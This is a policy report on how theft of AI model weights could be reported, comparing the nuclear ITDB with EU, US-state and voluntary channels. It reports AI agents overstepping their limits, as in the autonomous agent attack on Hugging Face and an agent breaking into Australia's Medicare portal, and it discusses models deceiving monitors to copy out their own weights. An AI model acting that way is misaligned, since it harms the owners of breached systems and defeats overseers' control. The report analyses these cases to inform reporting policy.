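In the Hugging Face attack, the victim and the company responsible each knew part of what had happened. The site announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, carrying out more than 17,000 actions within hours, and it was unclear at first whether the agent had taken data from customers or partners, the Californian broadcaster KQED reported. The site's co-founder later said publicly that he had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI then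 confirmed that its models were responsible. ITDB points of contact match a loss in one country with a discovery in another in much the same way, usually by telephone.

The strangest entry closely resembles the scams in the ITDB. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claims to have an unfinished Anthropic model of 7.72 terabytes in 772 pieces. The page lists one piece, along with code for loading the rest. The claim is unverified, and anyone can write a plausible description. Inviting people to run a stranger's code is also a common way to spread malicious software. But the seller in Georgia in 2006 also claimed to have a larger stock and brought a small sample, which was real.

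Only Anthropic can settle whether the piece is genuine, by comparing it with the company's own files. A public denial would not convince everybody, since a company with a real leak would also be tempted to deny it. If the piece were genuine and the company confirmed it publicly, every buyer would know the weights were worth having. A confidential channel would let the company tell only governments and hosting sites.

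### Copying through outputs, and giving weights away

Two practices produce something close to a stolen model without anyone taking a file from a developer's server.

Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers to a very large number of questions. Some Chinese developers used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to do this with American models, according to federal investigations summarized in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The underlying report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers in February 2026, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. China rejected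 an earlier round of claims, about the company DeepSeek, as "groundless", The Washington Times (2025) reported. The practice has continued, and in November 2026 thezvi's newsletter *AI #193* named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the new favourite target.

RAND includes distillation among its routes to weights because its subject is mimicry as well as theft, but a database should keep the two apart. In distillation, the original weights never leave the server. The copier still has to pay for training and gets a different model that shares some of the original's abilities. The developer can also see the evidence, since every question passes through its systems. Reports of suspicious accounts would be useful to other developers, and the House committee recommends sharing information about threats. But such reports would be frequent and could make the rare weight thefts harder to find, just as contaminated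 scrap came to outnumber smuggling in the ITDB.

The distinction matters for judging how common weight theft is. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the same hearing as Mahmood that leading AI researchers consistently attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and access to American chips. Stolen weights were not among the reasons they gave him. A competitor that can learn so much by querying a model has less need to steal its weights.

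Deliberate release is simpler, because the owner has decided to give the weights away. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. RAND observes that securing any particular copy of a model has no value once its developer has published it. An open release is therefore not an incident, however dangerous the model may be, but publishing weights by mistake is a leak.

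The categories can overlap. In the same month as the letter, the American government accused the Chinese company Moonshot of stealing from American firms to build its open model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. If the accusation is right, anybody can lawfully download a model built with illicitly obtained material. A channel for weight theft should leave such disputes to governments and courts.

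### How a developer would find out

A developer can learn of a theft from its own records, from a copy that turns up, or from someone who knows.

Records are the most useful of these, because they can reveal a theft that nobody intends to publicize. RAND expects even an SL2 system to log every sensitive use of the weights and keep track of copies, and an SL3 system to look automatically for unusual activity. Ding's case suggests that a company should keep its logs for years, since it may not know what to look for until later. But an intruder with enough control can delete or falsify logs, so at SL4 RAND wants hardware to protect them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's ordinary answers for signs that an attacker has hidden pieces of the weights in them.

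If a copy turns up unaltered, it is easy to recognize by its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Two files with the same checksum are for practical purposes identical, but changing a single number in the weights changes the checksum, so a careful thief can defeat the test. Developers can also hide a watermark in the copies they give to partners, which can help show whose copy leaked. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked version of his company's model carried one. If the thief keeps the file on his own machines and only lets others put questions to the model, an investigator has to judge from its answers, which is much less certain.

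Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. An intelligence service may therefore learn of a theft through its own spying before the developer notices anything. In a channel for weights, governments might have to send some of the most important reports to companies, and an agency would first have to decide whether the warning was worth the risk to its source.

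### Weights and nuclear material compared

Copying model weights leaves every authorized copy in place, so counting those copies later will not reveal the theft. Stealing a radioactive capsule leaves the store one short. The difference is smaller in practice, because accounting records at Luch and Glazov also failed to show thefts. But a plant can weigh its uranium again, and an inventory eventually exposed the loss at Sukhumi.

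This removes the most common starting point for a report. Most reports would instead begin with a suspicious log entry or a discovery, and often nobody would know when the theft took place, so yearly totals by incident date would be even less reliable than the ITDB's. A year with no reports would be nearly impossible to interpret, because a developer that filed nothing might not know that a foreign intelligence service was running its model.

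Recovery, which the IAEA offers governments as a reason to report, also mostly disappears for model weights. Police can seize a server, but they cannot establish that it held the only copy. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only network that spreads copies of open models among its users so that a model will survive if its host removes it. On 30 November the network listed 33 files or sets of files, about 936 gigabytes in all, and each matched the original exactly. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains. All of these models were already public, but the same method would preserve a stolen one.

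Sharing reports quickly could still limit the damage, because hosting sites could remove the files, other developers could close the same gap, and police could look for the thief. But at one gigabit per second, the copying in the earlier example would take little more than two hours, so a report that only just met the ITDB's 24-hour target would arrive most of a day too late to interrupt it. The form's question about whether the authorities have recovered the material would also have to change, perhaps to questions about where copies have appeared, whether anyone has taken them down, and whether the person responsible still has access.

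Many of the incidents in the ITDB are discovered when detectors at border posts or scrapyards pick up radiation. Weights cross borders over ordinary internet connections, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data. The closest equivalent to a scrapyard detector is a hosting site that compares each upload with a list of checksums from developers. Developers would not have to send the site their weights, but the check would catch only unaltered files that someone uploaded for the public. The record would therefore overstate leaks by enthusiasts and understate espionage by an amount that nobody could calculate. Any analysis of common methods, and any figures the channel gave to the press, would have the same bias.

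The ITDB also depends on national regulators and their licences. Governments generally don't license model weights or keep a national inventory of them. Possessing weights is no sign of wrongdoing either, since millions of people have lawfully downloaded open models. A channel for weights would need a different test, such as whether the holder has the developer's permission, and usually only the developer could apply it. A government official filing a report could then verify little of what the company said, whereas a nuclear regulator can send an inspector to check whether material is missing.

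Stolen model weights can lose their value over time, as some radioactive sources do. Enriched uranium stays usable indefinitely for practical purposes, but iridium-192, the isotope in many weld-inspection sources, loses half its activity about every 74 days, so about a thirtieth remains after a year. Weights do not decay, but better models overtake them. In July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA leaked, Meta released its successor for anyone to download. By 2026 Moonshot was claiming that its open model Kimi K3 beat some of the best closed models at certain tasks, though it trailed the leaders overall. A thief who steals last year's model may therefore gain little beyond what anyone can download for free.

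As newer models come out, stolen weights lose commercial value faster than they become less dangerous. A model that can help someone break into computers can still do so when it is two generations old, although defenders will have had time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. Some reports reach the ITDB years late. In a weights channel, reports that late would often concern models that hardly anyone still wanted to steal. They could still teach other developers how the thief got in, because a company may store its newest model the same way as the old one. A developer would also have less reason to keep an old report secret, so a weights channel could probably publish details sooner than the IAEA does.

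## Where weight theft must or may be reported today

Nuclear regulators learn of missing radioactive sources because licence holders must report them, and the ITDB passes on some of this information. No regulator licenses model weights, but the European Union (EU) and three American states now have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The state laws mention stolen weights but require a report only if the theft has led to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that had not yet caused either. The EU asks for a report within five days, though it is unclear whether the law itself requires developers to send one.

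As of December 2026, only the European and Californian rules are in force. The New York and Illinois rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Five days in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Models with systemic risk are broadly the most capable ones on the European market, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

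The Act does not specify how many days that is. The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a disputed case.

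A company that signs the Code agrees to send an initial report within a set time after learning that its model was involved in an incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights"
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

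Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission, and the bracketed "self-" extends the term to a model that copies itself out. The company must report a theft sooner than a death, presumably because a quick warning can still limit the damage from a breach. The deadline starts to run once the company has a reasonable suspicion, even if it is not certain.

The initial report contains much the same information as the ITDB form. It gives the dates, or the best approximation, along with the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. It also includes what the company is doing and what it recommends the authorities do, which the ITDB form does not cover. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of the incident's resolution. After a weight theft, a cautious company might send updates for years because it could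 never be sure that the last copy was gone.

The Code's wording fits a human thief poorly. The deadlines apply when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, and the later reports must describe the model outputs that contributed. These rules suit a model that hacks its way out of a test environment, but if an employee copies the weights to a disk, the model is involved only as the thing stolen and produces no outputs to report. The drafters probably meant to cover such theft, since they wrote "(self-)exfiltration" rather than "self-exfiltration", but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

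They could also appeal to the AI Act, whose definitions take precedence over the Code's. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include weight theft. A developer could reasonably call losing exclusive control of a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars serious harm to its property, but one that preferred not to report the theft could argue that the file is still on its server and works as well as before.

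Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. A signatory that follows the plain meaning of the Code would report a theft within five days. A company that never signed has only the Act's definition to follow and could probably defend a decision not to report.

### The injury condition in three states

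California's law came first, in September 2025. New York enacted its own later that year, and Illinois followed in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one regulatory template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. They apply to frontier models, meaning general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident". State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term as any of these:

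- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in an incident where the model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evaded control
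- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no harm. If nobody was hurt, a developer might still have to report a model that tricked its monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside server, but would not have to report a spy who copied the same file there. However valuable the weights are, their theft alone would not meet the $1 billion threshold, because the damage has to come from an incident in which the model itself did one of the listed things.

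An injury condition fits the purpose of these statutes, which lawmakers wrote to protect the public from AI systems. The findings at the start of California's law describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. On that view, a theft that injures no one is the company's own loss. "Unauthorized access" is also a broad phrase. Without some condition, it would cover an engineer who opened a folder without permission, and the office could receive a great many such reports.

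But an injury is a poor test of whether a theft matters. It would usually come long after the theft, too late for a warning to help anyone find the thief or fix the weakness the thief used. The developer would also have to know that its stolen model caused the injury, and it might never find out. A state that stole weights to help its own companies catch up might never injure anybody with them.

New York's legislature originally chose a different test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. A developer would have had to report such an event within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths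 or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The theft of an old or weak model would probably not have qualified, so the test would also have kept out trivial reports.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) reports that she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that took much of its wording from California and kept some of New York's provisions. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but replaced the list of events involving weights with California's wording, including its injury condition. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

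Illinois adopted the same condition. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the bill's final passage, has the same four categories and a 72-hour deadline.

All three laws require large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but not to tell anyone if weights are stolen. From 2028, the Illinois text also requires a yearly independent audit of whether the developer follows its published framework, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. An auditor could well discover a theft this way, though probably long afterwards.

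New York could widen its reporting rule without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the office in charge to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A regulation requiring developers to report thefts that cause no injury might fit under that power, but a developer could object that lawmakers had considered such a rule and dropped it.

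### After a state receives a report

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, within 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

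The reporting form resembles Part 1 of the ITDB's. It covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, which the ITDB does not allow. A security researcher who found stolen weights on a server could use this route, but only if someone had been injured.

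New York also has an equivalent of the point of contact. Every large frontier developer must give the office the names of three people who will answer its questions, a main contact and two alternates. The developers share the office's running costs.

The three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Officials can share them, and in California the possible recipients are the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sharing a report, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has nearly the same list of recipients. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase could include foreign governments, though a state financial regulator seems unlikely to share reports with them. A shared report would stay exempt from New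 York's disclosure law, but New York could not guarantee that a foreign government wouldn't release it under its own freedom of information law.

Each state will publish, or at least send to its lawmakers, a yearly report of anonymized and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. These reports are the nearest American equivalent of the IAEA's factsheet, but the ITDB pools reports from up to 145 States, while California will have only a handful of companies. Even a line as brief as "One developer reported the exfiltration of weights" would lead journalists to question those few companies. The law requires the office to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which may leave very little to publish. Because of the injury condition, a count of zero would not show how many thefts took place.

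### Voluntary channels in the United States

A developer with no duty to report may still want to warn others. The main federal law on voluntary sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, authorizes companies to share signs of an attack, and defences against it, with one another or the government. It also gives them some protection from lawsuits when they do. Under this law a developer could share the IP address an intruder connected from, but the mere fact that weights were stolen may not count as a sign of an attack. In September 2026 Congress set the law to expire on 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

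Developers also have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Weight theft would seem to count as a threat, but a developer might not want its competitors to know that its newest model has been stolen.

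The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread information about threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Several American industries, including banking and electricity, already have such centres, where companies share warnings about attacks. The government does not treat AI developers as a critical infrastructure sector of their own. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to do so and to put CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in charge of protecting models and data centres.

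Two newer federal bodies deal with a related problem, the software flaws that advanced AI models find. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that, after an executive order in June 2026, the administration set up a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share these flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that came out of the order. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle, which checks reported flaws, removes duplicates and gets fixes to software companies and system operators. Participation is voluntary, and questions about liability and confidentiality remain open.

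Gold Eagle covers software flaws, not thefts, but if a thief reached the weights through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer could report the flaw without mentioning the theft. Other companies would get the most useful part of the warning. They would not learn that somebody was using the flaw to go after weights, which might have helped them decide where to look first.

The other new body is President Trump's AI task force under Jay Clayton, which has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. At its meeting on 12 November, members discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes described these as possible approaches, with no rule adopted. If a federal rule is adopted, California and New York may let developers comply with it instead of the state's own rule, provided it is equivalent or stricter. CISA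 has no seat on the task force, and experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, thought the group could have trouble dealing with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, got far more attention than any of these, but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reports under it go to an independent committee of each company's board. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) are mostly about how models behave, including a promise that they will not hack into systems in unintended ways, and theft by people is at most a side issue. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the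 companies will meet regularly to agree standards, but that there is no common auditor or testing method. The companies could use those meetings to agree a shared rule on reporting theft.

### Channels between governments

Government AI institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The network's initial priorities were AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment, which concern research more than incident reporting. But officials who run tests together know whom to call in other governments, as the ITDB's points of contact do.

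In September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel specifically for incidents. Their statements match closely except in terminology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term. China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

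Neither passage defines an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the important questions are whether the text defines one and who is at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. His first example of a possible incident was "a stolen model?" The United States and China were still developing the channel on 12 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as covering serious incidents that involve either country's models.

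The channel would most likely be used to prevent misunderstandings. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Weight theft would be much more awkward to discuss, because members of Congress and security experts see China as the most likely thief. An American official who reported a theft through the channel might alert the thief that it had been detected. The channel would be more useful if a criminal group had stolen weights and both governments feared what it might do with them.

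### The duties and channels compared

The table covers the legal duties and the official channels that exist or that governments have announced. The Illinois entries follow the engrossed text.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Who else may read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Providers of the most capable models that have signed | AI Office | Serious incidents, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days for exfiltration | National authorities, as applicable | No provision for publishing incident reports |
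| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident; weight theft only with death or injury | 15 days | Attorney General, legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers; the public may | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | 72 hours | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion | Yearly anonymized summary from 2028 |
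| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers; the public may | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Same as California | 72 hours | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Yearly anonymized summary by 2029 |
| White House accord | Company teams and outside auditors | The company's own board committee | Problems with a company's controls | None | No provision | No provision |
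| Gold Eagle | AI developers and infrastructure operators, voluntarily | Treasury, CISA and Pentagon | Software flaws found with AI | None | Software companies, system operators, federal agencies | Flaws, through coordinated disclosure |
| US–China channel | Either government | The other government | "Incidents", without a definition in the September statements | None in those statements | No provision in those statements | No provision in those statements |

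### Weights copied, nobody hurt

Suppose a developer in San Francisco finds from its logs on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone used a former contractor's account to copy the complete weights of its newest model three weeks earlier. The model is on sale in Europe and across the United States, and its training passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No copy has appeared online, and nobody has been injured.

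California's rule is in force, but the developer has no duty to report, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it also requires a critical safety incident. The developer would not have to report to New York or Illinois even if it discovered the theft a month later, after their laws had taken effect.

The developer could still tell California about the theft. The law encourages voluntary reports about smaller models, but only of critical safety incidents, and this theft is not one. For the same reason, the law's exemption from public-records requests would not cover the report. The state might be able to withhold it on other grounds, such as trade secrecy, but the developer would lack the clearest protection the law offers.

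Under the EU Code, a signatory would have until Saturday 12 December to send the AI Office an initial report. It would give the date of the copying, explain what it knew about the contractor's account, and record that the culprit was unknown. Its first update would be due by 9 January. If the developer had not signed, its lawyers would have to decide whether the theft was serious harm to property under the AI Act, and they might advise waiting. The position would be even less clear if the stolen model had not yet gone on sale in Europe, and unreleased models are the ones a thief would most want.

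Under the accord, the board committee would presumably hear about the theft if it exposed a failure in the company's controls. The developer could send the intruder's technical traces to other companies and report any software flaw the intruder used to Gold Eagle. It could also call the FBI, as any victim of a crime can. All of this is voluntary, and a developer that did none of it would not break any American AI law.

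Small changes to the scenario or the law would produce very different reporting duties. If the logs showed that the model itself had copied the weights after deceiving the company's monitoring, and this pointed to a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to report to California by 22 December. If New York's original text were in force, the company would have to report the contractor's theft by Thursday 10 December, as long as the model was capable enough for its loss to show an increased risk of critical harm.

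Or suppose that in May 2027 criminals use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The November theft would then have resulted in a death, and once the developer had reason to connect the two, it would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. The first compulsory American report would arrive about six months after the theft.

### From one government to many

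None of the channels in the table carries a confidential report of weight theft from one government to many others, as the ITDB does for uranium and radioactive sources. Reports under the state laws go to the federal government and other agencies. The US–China channel connects only two governments, and the Frontier Model Forum connects many parties, but they are companies.

The European rules come closest to an international channel, because a company's report to the AI Office may also go to national authorities, and so to more than one government. Those authorities receive it as joint enforcers of a single law. Britain, Japan and the United States are outside that arrangement, and the Code has no procedure for telling them.

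Allied intelligence services presumably warn one another about some thefts, and officials at the AI institutes may do so informally. A country without a close ally among them would not hear about thefts this way. If the San Francisco developer did tell the American government, an official who wanted to alert twenty other governments would have no common form and no agreed list of recipients. Those recipients would have made no general promise to keep the report confidential.

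## Whether developers and governments would report voluntarily

The San Francisco developer in the last section was free to tell its government about the contractor's theft, and that government was free to tell twenty others. A confidential channel would give them a form and a list of recipients, but they might still say nothing. The claim that they would use it rests on four premises:

- the victim knows that someone has taken the weights
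- reporting brings the victim something it would not otherwise get
- nobody will turn the report against the victim
- the thief is not among the people who read it

A theft is reported to the channel only if all four premises hold. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, about a quarter of thefts would be reported. In practice, the premises tend to fail together. For example, a capable intelligence service is harder to detect than a disgruntled employee, and it works for a government that may be reading the reports.

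### Knowing about the theft

A developer cannot report that its weights were copied if it has not noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was similarly unaware of the breach until OpenAI told it in September.

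OpenAI did not know at first either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, dates the break-in to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The evidence may have been in the company's own records for more than seven weeks before anyone looked.

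Developers would probably discover many weight thefts in the same way, if at all. Such a search is voluntary, and a company that fears what it might have to report has a reason not to start one. A channel's terms may therefore affect how hard developers look as well as what they report. A channel that took reports only from victims would also miss whatever intelligence services and hosting sites discover first.

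### What a report would bring

Nobody can promise a developer that it will recover stolen copies of its weights, so it needs another incentive to report. The most valuable is probably government help while the intruder is still in its network. An intelligence service may recognize the intruder's methods and tell the developer where else to look.

Supporters of information sharing cite the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that targeted American telephone networks. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article by the American law firm Wiley Rein, cooperation between companies, the FBI and other agencies contained the intruders in the United States and led to information being shared with 80 other countries the group had targeted. The firm favours the law that protects such cooperation, and nobody can say how the response would have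 gone without the law. The telephone companies were also dealing with an intruder still in their networks. A developer that learns of a theft three weeks late, when the thief may be gone, has less to gain from calling for help.

Warnings from other victims are also valuable, but if the channel tied access to membership, as the ITDB does, a developer would receive them whether or not it reported. Each developer would do best if the others reported and it kept quiet. A small group may overcome this problem more easily than a large one. Each of half a dozen leading developers would have a fair chance of being the next victim, and the others would eventually notice if a member never contributed.

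The United States has tried sharing on a much larger scale. Since 2016 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), through which companies and public bodies exchange signs of attack and defences against it directly between their computers. Participation is free and voluntary, and CISA removes the identity of the source. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, an internal watchdog, gave these figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

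| Year | Participants | Indicators and defences shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single participants caused the largest swings in volume. Volume collapsed in 2022 when one federal body that had shared about 9 million items stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because of one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the collection open to everyone and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

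The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on weak recruitment, The Record reported. The information itself was also a problem. DHS OIG (2022) had earlier found limited progress in improving its quality, and industry officials told a House panel that it came late and lacked context, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Reps Say DHS Can Improve Quality, Timeliness Of Cyber Threat Information*. One of them, Robert Mayer of the trade association USTelecom, said the benefits to companies have to equal or outweigh the costs. CISA officials told the inspector general that participants minded the volume of information less than the difficulty of picking out what mattered to their own sector.

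Sharing as a whole may not have declined. Seven federal inspectors general, who looked at email, written reports and meetings as well as AIS, concluded in the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. Some organizations may have left AIS for smaller groups that suited them better. That would be encouraging for a weights channel, which would handle a few reports a year, each of which would need someone to explain it.

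### What a developer risks

Investors value a developer partly because it has a model that nobody else has, so news of a theft could lower its share price or its valuation in the next funding round. A listed company may have to tell shareholders about a large enough loss anyway, and a confidential channel could not release it from that duty. Customers would worry that the intruder had also taken their data, and competitors' sales staff would encourage that worry.

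The report could become evidence against the company. If criminals used the stolen model to hurt someone, the injured person's lawyers could use the dated report to show when the company knew about the theft. Antitrust law is another worry, because a few companies that dominate a market attract suspicion when they exchange information in private.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections. Companies may share cybersecurity information with one another without antitrust liability. The information they share is exempt from freedom of information laws and keeps any legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

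The law may not protect a report containing only the fact that a model was stolen, and if an employee copied files he was allowed to open, there may be no sign of an attack to share. The antitrust exemption would presumably not cover an agreement among developers to postpone a release after a theft. None of the listed protections would stop a lawsuit over the poor security that allowed the theft.

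Congress has also renewed the law for only months at a time. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), and it now runs until 11 December 2026. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal over free speech concerns.

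The House has included an extension of the law through 2035 in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep it there. But a Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's prospects as uncertain now that Democrats are about to take over both chambers. If the law expires, information the government obtained before then stays protected. A developer that discovered a theft on 7 December could therefore file a protected report that week without knowing whether its January update would have the same protection.

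It is hard to tell how much this legal protection matters to companies. The law was in force throughout the years when AIS shrank from 304 participants to 105, so legal protection alone does not make organizations share. The 2025 lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But the lapse was short, companies could expect Congress to renew the law, and the later renewal was retroactive. Companies might also be much more careful about admitting that a model was stolen than about passing on a suspicious internet address.

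### Why pilots report

American aviation's heavily used voluntary reporting scheme began after one airline's warning failed to reach another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. Similarly, an AI developer that quietly fixes the weakness a thief exploited leaves its competitors unaware of a weakness they may share.

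The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975. An early FAA form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but pilots who used it would have been reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. That August the FAA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA says it was chosen because the public trusted it and because people are reassured by reporting to neither their employer nor the regulator.

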